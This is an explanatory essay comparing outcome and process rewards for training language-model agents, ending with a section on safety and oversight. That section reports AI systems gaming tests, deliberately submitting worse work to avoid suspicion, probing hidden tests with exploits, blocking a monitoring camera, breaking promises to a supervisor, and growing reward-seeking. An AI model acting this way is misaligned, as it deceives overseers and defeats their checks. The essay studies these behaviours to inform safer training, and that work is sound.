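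Better credit assignment can't explain the gap either, because the process reward was a single number for the whole answer and GRPO gave every step in that answer the same credit. The process reward helped because wrong answers could get different scores. If five attempts all fail but get between one and three of four steps right, they all get the same outcome reward, but those with more correct steps get a higher process reward.

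The paper's abstract reports that process reward led to sounder reasoning steps and more suitable lengths, but its results show the reverse for pure process reward. These measurements cover only 45 problems, and the reasoning was sound in 10 answers with pure process reward, 18 with outcome reward and 27 with the 90% mix. The mix was nearly as accurate as pure process reward and produced much better reasoning, so it was the more attractive choice in this experiment.

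### When every attempt scores the same

GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ attempts at a task get the same pass-or-fail reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
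| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |

These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. If difficulty varies, fewer groups give a signal at the same average success rate. For example, an agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 50%, but no group gives it a signal.

Step scores can restore a training signal at both ends of this range. When every attempt fails, they can lead the agent towards its first success. But once every attempt succeeds, they are the only signal left, so the agent may change its habits to raise its step scores without fixing any more bugs. This is a good reason to switch step scores off once the agent has become reliable.

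*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) describes a run that lost its training signal entirely. The agent, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, read documents over at most three turns to answer HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several sources. The outcome reward was F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, and an answer in the wrong format earned −2. CIGPO also rewarded each reading turn by the rise in a frozen model's log-probability of the right answer.

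| Training step | F1, outcome only | Wrong format, outcome only | F1, with turn rewards | Wrong format, with turn rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 59.1% | 0.252 | 59.1% |
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% | 0.429 | 31.5% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% | 0.432 | 4.4% |
| 150 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.471 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.518 | 12.3% |

By the end of the outcome-only run, every attempt earned −2, so all the GRPO scores were zero. Dou calls this a deadlock, which explains why the agent never recovered but not how it reached that state. At step 50, when about one attempt in five had the wrong format, both attempts in a group would have failed this way only about 4% of the time. The agent could still have learned to keep the format from most groups.

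The groups contained only two attempts, which probably made training fragile. When two attempts get different rewards, their scores are equal and opposite regardless of the size of the difference, so an F1 of 0.51 against 0.50 changes the policy as much as a right answer against a broken one. Training also gets stuck sooner with small groups because they are more likely to contain only format errors. When 90.5% of attempts have format errors, this happens in 82% of groups of two, compared with 45% of groups of eight.

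The two versions were level at step 50, so the turn rewards helped by keeping the agent learning after that, not by making it learn faster. Even then the improvement was uneven, because the share of exactly right answers fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0% at step 200 while F1 rose. Larger groups or a different format penalty might have kept the outcome-only agent stable without turn rewards.

### The same reward with different credit

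*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) reports a much larger gain, but it compares two ways of using process rewards, not process rewards with outcome rewards. The agent, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had ten turns to identify a secret number by asking questions. Both versions earned a reward at each turn, mainly for the share of remaining candidates that the answer ruled out. One version gave every turn the total of these rewards. The other, ECHO, compared each turn's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same turn.

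Late in training, ECHO solved 66.1% of games, and the version with total rewards solved 17.1%. In a separate evaluation, which could include larger numbers than those in training, ECHO solved 45.3%, the version with total rewards 14.7%, and the untrained model 8.0%. The result was consistent across three training runs of each version. So a developer who collects step rewards and then spreads their total evenly over the attempt can lose most of the benefit of step rewards.

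The game suits ECHO unusually well. ECHO credits each turn only with its own reward, which does no harm here because a question that rules out half the candidates is the best choice both for that turn and for the whole game. If the bug-repair agent reads a configuration file at turn 3 and needs it at turn 15, a score for immediate progress could miss the value of reading it. The game also allows an exact count of the remaining candidates, whereas a coding agent has no comparable list of possible repairs.

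### When outcome reward does better

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for fixing the training algorithm before adding step scores in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They trained search agents with GRPO and outcome rewards, and all four versions collapsed within about 300 training steps.

They propose that a credit-assignment error is the cause. Failed attempts often begin with a good search. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers in one run began with a search that found the same documents as a successful attempt. GRPO penalises those searches along with the rest of the failed attempt, which also makes successful attempts less likely because they start in nearly the same way. As the agent becomes less certain, the penalties have larger effects, and training eventually breaks down.

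The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes an action less likely if that action came from an attempt that scored at or above the group's average. It needs no step scores. The table shows the share of exactly right answers, averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, GRPO | 31.2% | 35.0% |
| Outcome reward, PPO | 30.3% | 43.1% |
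| StepSearch (rewards for finding the right documents) | 31.1% | 38.2% |
| Tree-GRPO (turn-level credit from branching attempts) | 42.4% | 43.9% |
| Outcome reward, GRPO with LLDS | 44.0% | 48.0% |

The outcome-reward rows are for the base models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the choice between two standard algorithms changed the outcome-trained agent's score by 8 points. PPO with outcome reward almost matched Tree-GRPO and beat StepSearch. A researcher who compares process reward only with unstable GRPO could easily attribute to the step scores an improvement that a better algorithm alone would have produced.

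The comparison is not entirely fair to step-level methods, because StepSearch and Tree-GRPO were trained without the stabiliser and might also have improved with it. For the smaller model, Deng and colleagues also used a variant of LLDS that protects the final answer less, after finding that the agent tended to search only once. With ordinary LLDS, that model scored 36.0%, well below Tree-GRPO. The results show that outcome reward can be enough to train good search agents, though step-level signals might still improve a stable algorithm.

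Process reward also did worse than outcome reward in a more direct test, the VeriGate experiments on mathematics. Learned step scores helped on problems where every attempt failed, but hurt performance when they replaced checked final answers on every problem.

### How much can a learner recover from outcomes?

A theoretical result explains why outcome reward can do so well. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed collection of $n$ attempts in which each step earned some reward but the learner sees only the total. The learner can look for step rewards whose sums fit the totals:

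$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^{(i)}, a_t^{(i)}) - R_i \Big)^2$$

$H$ is the horizon and $R_i$ is the total reward for attempt $i$. If reading the error message and editing the right line together earn 0.8, and reading alone earns 0.3, the edit is worth 0.5. The learner can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any algorithm that requires them.

Jia and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most about

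$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, one of which must be the true one, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage. To compute it, take each action in each state, divide how often the new policy would take it by how often it occurs in the data, and keep the largest ratio.

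This makes outcome data about as useful as step data, apart from a factor that grows as a power of the horizon. Earlier analyses used a much larger ratio that compares whole attempts. Suppose an attempt has twenty steps with two possible actions each, the actions in the data were chosen at random, and the new policy always picks the first. Any given sequence of twenty actions occurs about once in a million ($2^{20}$) attempts, but each action occurs half the time at its step. The ratio for whole attempts is therefore about a million, while $C$ is 2 if the state doesn't depend on earlier choices.

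Habits reduce coverage. If 99% of attempts open with a file listing, a policy that always skips it has a ratio of 100 at the opening step, so reaching the same bound takes 100 times as many attempts as with a ratio of 1. Forcing the agent to try skipping the listing would solve this, but step scores alone wouldn't, because nobody can score an action that the agent hardly ever takes.

The guarantee is also weaker for language-model agents. Their state includes everything they have read and written, so by the last step it contains all their earlier choices, and $C$ becomes as large as the ratio for whole attempts. The same ratio applies to step data, so the two kinds of data may still be comparable, but the bound is then little help in estimating how many attempts a real agent needs.

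Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy is a sound process reward, while its action values $Q$ may not be. If listing the files leaves an agent's chance of success at 50%, that step has an advantage of 0 but a $Q$ of 0.5. An agent rewarded with $Q$ at every step could therefore gain by adding such idle steps. In a deterministic environment, advantages add up to the final reward minus the starting value, so idle steps don't increase the total.

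Outcome labels can teach a model to check steps. Fan and colleagues show that this works when correctness isn't obvious at a glance, the model learns to predict results accurately, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the result. Agent tasks often don't meet the last condition.

### When the gap becomes large

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many more attempts training requires without step rewards. When the goal is to maximize the sum of rewards over $H$ steps, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with outcome labels in the worst case. The corresponding lower bound with step labels is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, a twenty-step task can need about twenty times as many attempts with outcome labels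 as with step labels.

The gap is far larger when an attempt succeeds only if every step does. Imagine a lock with twenty two-way switches and a record of random attempts to open it. With step labels, a single attempt shows which switches are wrong. With outcome labels, only one random attempt in about a million opens the lock, and the others reveal almost nothing. Ren and Xie prove that the average shortfall from the best policy is at least

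$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\big)$$

in the worst case. Getting it below 1/8 takes more than $2^{H-2}$ attempts, or 262,144 for twenty steps. The environment in their proof is deterministic and the coverage ratio is at most 2, so neither chance nor poor coverage of single actions is to blame.

This does not contradict Jia and colleagues, because the difficulty moves from the reward to the coverage. One can write any final reward as a sum of step rewards by setting every reward before the last step to zero. But the reward for the last switch depends on the other nineteen, so the state must then record their positions. The data contain the winning state and action about once in a million attempts, so $C$ rises to a million.

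An agent that collects its own attempts faces the same problem before its first success. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a policy starts with even odds of getting each of $H$ steps right. With outcome reward, the number of attempts needed grows like $2^H$. If a scorer can identify and reward the correct opening part of each attempt, the paper gives an upper bound on the number of attempts proportional to $H \log(H/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted failure rate.

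In this model, success depends heavily on the starting policy. With twenty steps, an agent that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, but one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts. Most language-model agents start with considerable skill and can often undo a mistake, so a typical coding task is much less like the lock than its length suggests.

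Even short tasks can have a large gap. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct two-step tasks whose reward depends on $d$ hidden numbers. Learning takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with step rewards, but the number grows exponentially in $d$ with outcomes alone. But they also prove that an agent can explore successfully from outcomes when a modest set of situations covers everything the policies can reach, with a bound about $H$ times the one for step rewards.

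Their algorithm has to estimate rewards and values together, because fitting the rewards first can trap the agent in a region where it learns nothing from new attempts. GRPO estimates neither, so none of these guarantees apply to it. Jia and colleagues conclude that observed gaps between outcome and process reward probably come from the algorithms. Deng and colleagues' improvement without step scores fits this view, although it cannot rule out a remaining gap in information.

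### Comparing at equal cost

Comparing the two rewards at an equal number of attempts favours process reward, because it provides many more labels per attempt. Palandye and colleagues used the same number of attempts for both rewards, but their process reward also drew on reference solutions averaging about 3.7 steps. Their dataset already contained these solutions, but for most agent tasks someone would have to produce them.

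The worst-case bounds give a rough way to include these costs. Suppose process reward needs $N$ attempts and outcome reward needs $HN$. Let an attempt cost $a$, a step score $s$ and a final check $f$. The totals are

$$N(a + Hs) \quad \text{and} \quad HN(a + f)$$

Process reward is therefore cheaper when

$$s < f + a\Big(1 - \frac1H\Big)$$

For a twenty-step task, scoring every step is cheaper than checking only the outcome if each step score costs less than one final check plus 95% of the cost of running an attempt. If labels are the only expense and each has the same price, the two methods cost the same.

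A model that scores all twenty steps in one reading easily meets this condition if its scores are right. Scoring a step by eight restarts doesn't, because the restarts take about as much computation as four whole attempts on average. Whether human labels meet it depends on how expensive the agent is to run. The calculation ignores errors in the step scores, and it greatly understates the value of step scores for a task like the twenty-switch lock.

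According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), training a verifier, rather than a policy, takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many solutions with outcome labels as with step labels, where $n$ is the number of steps. For twelve-step solutions, that is roughly five times as many. But step labeling requires twelve labels per solution and outcome labeling only one, so the outcome-trained verifier would use fewer than half as many labels in total. A developer could also label only every $k$-th step, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines as an intermediate option between step and outcome labels.

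Compute is harder to compare, because step scores can require a judge model, a frozen reference model or extra restarts. A fair experiment would give both agents the same total compute and the same stabiliser. The outcome-trained agent could use the compute it doesn't need for step scores on larger groups or more training steps.

### Which reward suits which task?

Outcome reward is the sensible starting point for the bug-repair agent that succeeds on half its attempts and has a reliable test. Step scores become more attractive if the agent almost never repairs a bug, or if the test often passes bad repairs. When several conditions in the table apply, the reliability of the step scores should usually decide the choice, because training on unreliable step scores can produce a worse agent than outcome reward would.

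| Condition | Reward to prefer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent almost never succeeds | Mixed, with step scores where every attempt fails | Moderate: VeriGate's gains in mathematics, supported by theory |
| It succeeds on 10% to 90% of attempts at most tasks | Outcome | Moderate: most groups of eight give a signal, and stabilised search agents did well |
| It almost always succeeds | Outcome, with step scores off | Weak: follows from how GRPO scores groups |
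| The task is long, but the agent can undo mistakes | Outcome, with finer division of credit | Moderate: gains on simulated tasks, mostly with small models |
| The task is long and every step must be right | Process, or rewards at checkpoints | Strong in theory, with little direct testing on agents |
| Step scores are exact | Process or mixed, with credit given turn by turn | Moderate: arithmetic and the number game, both with small models |
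| A learned scorer may be wrong | Outcome, or step scores tied to the result | Fairly strong: VeriGate and repeated cases of reward hacking |
| The final check is reliable | Outcome as the main reward | Fairly strong |
| The final check often passes flawed work | Mixed, with an independent source of step scores | Weak for agents: mainly the early work on mathematics |
| A step score costs more than another attempt | Outcome | Weak: a worst-case calculation |
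| Accurate step scores are almost free | Mixed | Moderate: the 90% mix on arithmetic and CIGPO's stable run |

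## What does each kind of reward mean for safety and oversight?

An outcome reward depends only on the result, not on how the agent achieves it. If the bug-repair agent makes the final test pass by rewriting the test, it gets the same reward of 1 as it would for a working repair, and training makes it more likely to rewrite the test again.

Capable models do find such means. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several recent cases. In one, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Anyone who read those steps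 would have rejected them, but they don't count against the model when the score depends only on the result.

### The case for supervising the process

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research non-profit, argued that developers should build AI systems out of steps that people understand and train them on the quality of those steps. A long-range forecast or a policy decision doesn't produce a result in time to train on, they said, but a person can check the reasoning behind it today. They also considered outcome training less safe, because the harder a system optimises a measure of results, the more it exploits any gap between that measure and what people want. They warned that once a field had settled on outcome training, switching would be hard.

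Uesato and colleagues found that outcome-trained models more often reached right answers through wrong steps, which gives the argument some support. But many process rewards don't have the safety benefit Ought had in mind. If a developer scores steps by restarting the agent and measuring how often it then succeeds, rewriting the test scores very well because it makes success almost certain. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of actions, so if rewriting the test was the best action before, it still is. These methods help an agent learn faster from the final reward, including how to exploit it. The safety case applies only when a person or a trusted model judges the step itself.

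### MONA: approval now, no credit from later

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method in 2025. They called it MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with all the reward that follows it, MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

$$r_t + \text{approval}(s_t, a_t)$$

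The agent is short-sighted because later events don't change the credit an earlier step receives. The overseer supplies the foresight by approving steps that look like part of a good plan.

In one MONA experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The final reward depended on whether the code passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivially easy tests. Its reward went up while its code did worse on a separate set of correct tests. Under MONA, a second language model judged the tests when they were written, and the later reward for passing them trained only the code-writing step. The model then had no incentive to make the tests easy, and the quality of its code did not decline.

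The later reward has to be cut off, because adding approval to it may not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time, and that the overseer only mildly prefers thorough tests.

| First step | Later reward | Approval | Credit from later reward | Credit from both | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
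| Trivial tests | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

With both terms in the reward, trivial tests still earn more. Under MONA, even a mild preference from the overseer determines which tests earn more, and the overseer doesn't have to realise that trivial tests are the first half of an exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested longer tasks in a small grid world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more boxes for extra reward. The MONA agent did not learn this, because blocking the camera increases reward only several moves later.

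### What approval costs

MONA removes exploits that span several steps, but not those that fit within one. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognises the specific tests and returns the expected answers, because writing the code and passing the tests belong to the same step. The protection depends on how the developer divides the task into steps. If a coding agent writes and runs a long script in a single turn, that one step can contain many actions.

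The method also limits the agent to plans that the overseer can judge. With ordinary training, an agent can learn from results that it helps to read a configuration file long before it needs the file. A MONA agent learns this only if the overseer already understands why the file matters. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this can reduce performance, most of all on tasks where the best strategy would surprise the overseers. The loss should be small where people already know how to do the work well, as in much ordinary programming.

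A more awkward objection is that approval can reward the appearance of good work. In the earlier experiments on learned step scorers, models earned high scores with elaborate but flawed solutions. Approval could also teach useless habits. An opening file listing looks sensible, so an overseer would probably approve it every time. Outcome reward with a penalty for each step would eventually discourage the listing if it wasted a turn, but under MONA the agent would keep it for as long as the overseer approved.

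Overseers could improve their judgment by learning from results and approving the kinds of step that led to success in the past, but this would let later reward influence earlier steps again. The more closely approval follows results, the more a MONA agent behaves like one trained on outcomes. For example, an overseer who had seen trivial tests lead to high scores might start to approve them.

MONA makes credit assignment much easier because it doesn't divide later reward among earlier turns. In a twenty-turn episode, the first turn's credit contains no noise from the nineteen turns that follow.

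### When reward reaches the written reasoning

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can hide a behaviour without removing it. Developers who want to check that reasoning for misconduct therefore try to avoid using it to compute the reward.

Developers can accidentally expose a model's reasoning to the reward function during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). In the most recent, a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had gone unnoticed in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The third incident, involving Claude Opus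 4, seems to have resulted from confusion within Anthropic about whether it wanted to avoid such exposure.

The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random inputs to the reward function. At an error rate of 8%, the chance that at least one contains reasoning is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or more than 99.9%. At 0.01%, that chance is only about 1%. A better test for rare errors is to change the reasoning in many stored attempts, leave everything else alone, and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

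It is unclear how much harm the accidents did. One of the post's authors thinks that Claude models put less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but does not think these incidents are the main cause. The author suggests instead that the models don't separate reasoning from output very sharply. If a model sometimes thinks aloud in its answer, training on the answer also shapes how it thinks in the reasoning. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward function would then only reduce the training pressure on it.

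Redwood also points out that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how easily reward is applied where nobody intended it than of the state of Anthropic's safety work in general.

### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

An agent can learn which actions score well without any concept of a score. It can also learn to work out what its grader will reward and then do that, which Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call reward-seeking. This tendency is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

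To separate the two, they changed what the model believed about its grader by fine-tuning copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version, the documents described a grader that prefers one way of writing Python code and users who prefer the opposite. In the other, the preferences were swapped. If the model's code follows the grader's supposed preference in both versions, the belief about the grader must be influencing it.

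The opposing party matters because, when documents in early trials described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's preferred style to please the users. Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in documents instead of the prompt because a model may suspect a test if it reads them in a prompt.

If $R$ is the rate at which the model uses a given style, the measure is the difference in log-odds between the two versions:

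$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants it}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants the opposite}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the grader's preference outweighs the other party's. Log-odds allow comparisons between styles the model uses often and styles it rarely uses.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an imaginary EU law. To cover six pairs of parties, three coding styles and two directions, they fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, $\Delta$ trended upward during training in all three pairs that included the grader. It stayed flat or changed relatively little in the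 three pairs without the grader, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything the documents described.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then faced a task it could finish only by breaking the promise. In one version, the documents described leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. The other version reversed this.

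| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader wants completion | Broke the promise, grader wants honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The documents did not teach the late checkpoint to lie, since it already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any. The large change came when it believed that the grader wants honesty. It then kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did. Its honesty had become more dependent on what it thought would score well. That is useful to a developer as long as the model believes its grader rewards honesty, but worrying if it ever concludes that nobody is grading. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

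Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models they had trained to favour a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested models that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding style, a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The corresponding figures for Kimi K2.5 were 15 and 2. Training that rewards cheating therefore seems to make models more sensitive to their grader in general, though by very different amounts.

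### How far one training run can take the argument

The o3 result is the best direct evidence so far that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but it comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues report a probability of essentially 1 that the average gap rose between the first and last checkpoints. That figure accounts only for randomness in sampling the models' answers, not for chance differences between training runs. The gap rose clearly on short Python problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on two of the other coding evaluations.

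Later checkpoints might also absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and concluded that none accounts for the change.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so the result doesn't refute the original finding. But it makes it harder to assume that every model trained on outcomes will become a reward-seeker.

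The o3 study also does not compare outcome reward with process reward. Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based training is the main driver, but they did not train a version of o3 on step scores. An overseer who approves steps is also a grader, so a MONA agent that learned to predict its overseer's preferences and cared about nothing else would be a reward-seeker by the study's definition. MONA limits how far ahead such an agent would plan to get its reward.

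### Why a general trait can outgrow local skills

The blog post *Physics of RL* offers a toy model of how reward-seeking might spread. On a single task, it closely resembles the two-step model of early habits, with reasoning about the grader replacing the early step. Here $e$ is the probability that an attempt includes such reasoning, $u_1$ is the success rate with it, and $u_0$ is the success rate without it. The post calls $u_0$ the local skill because it reflects habits that work in one environment but may not help in the next.

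Suppose that reasoning about the grader starts out rare but helps, with $u_1 = 0.6$ and $u_0 = 0.2$. On a single task, nearly all the practice happens in attempts without grader reasoning, so the local skill usually improves first, and $u_0$ catches up with $u_1$ before $e$ grows much.

Training on many environments changes the race if the trait transfers between them and the local skills don't. In the simplest case, each of $N$ environments passes its whole push towards grader reasoning on to all the others. With the gradients of the two-step model and a learning rate of 1, a small $e$ then grows as

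$$\frac{de}{dt} \approx N e^2 (u_1 - u_0)$$

Dividing by $e^2$ and integrating from the starting value $e_0$ gives

$$\frac{1}{e_0} - \frac{1}{e} \approx N G, \qquad G = \int (u_1 - u_0)\, dt$$

where $G$ adds up the trait's lead until the local skill catches up. The trait takes over if $NG$ reaches about $1/e_0$ before then. If both skills learn equally fast, $G$ is about 1.9 for these starting values.

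| Attempts with grader reasoning at the start | Environments needed for it to take over |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 50 |
| 0.1% | about 500 |
| 0.01% | about 5,000 |

With a single environment, a trait that starts at 1% would reach only about 1.02% before losing its lead. A trait that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments, so plotting the number of environments against the trait's starting frequency gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL* reports a roughly straight line, and simulations with environments that differ from one another gave a similar pattern.

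The result depends on the difference in transfer. If the local skill transferred just as completely, the agent would also learn it $N$ times faster. $G$ would shrink to $G/N$, and adding environments would make no difference.

The post calls several of its model's assumptions unrealistic, including that an attempt either involves reasoning about the grader or doesn't, and that getting better at a task in one way never helps with the other. Real models probably use the same coding ability whether or not they are thinking about the grader. One commenter noted that arithmetic helps in many environments but isn't reward-seeking. The post's model applies to any trait that helps widely, so varied training should also favour careful checking of one's own work.

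The author proposed testing the theory on small models in which experimenters could set the initial advantage and measure the transfer. Such a test should also hold total training fixed, because the toy model trains on every environment until learning levels off, so more environments also mean more training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition in December 2026. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and they tested it on different training pipelines and models.

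### A trait that pays is not a useless habit

Reasoning about the grader can spread because it raises reward, while a useless file listing spreads without raising it, so the two need different remedies. Larger groups and finer credit reduce the accidental reinforcement of the listing, and a small penalty per step can remove it. These improvements in credit assignment would reinforce grader reasoning faster, because the credit it receives is correct. A developer who wants to discourage grader reasoning has to change what earns reward, for example by fixing a test that the agent can pass without doing the task.

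In the toy model, the distinction can fade with time. Both approaches can eventually reach perfect success, and an agent trained without grader reasoning would then do just as well. Grader reasoning would then be a locked-in habit, or a leftover if the local skill had also had enough practice. The distinction won't fade while the grader has flaws that only an agent looking for them will find, because grader reasoning then keeps earning reward that honest work cannot.
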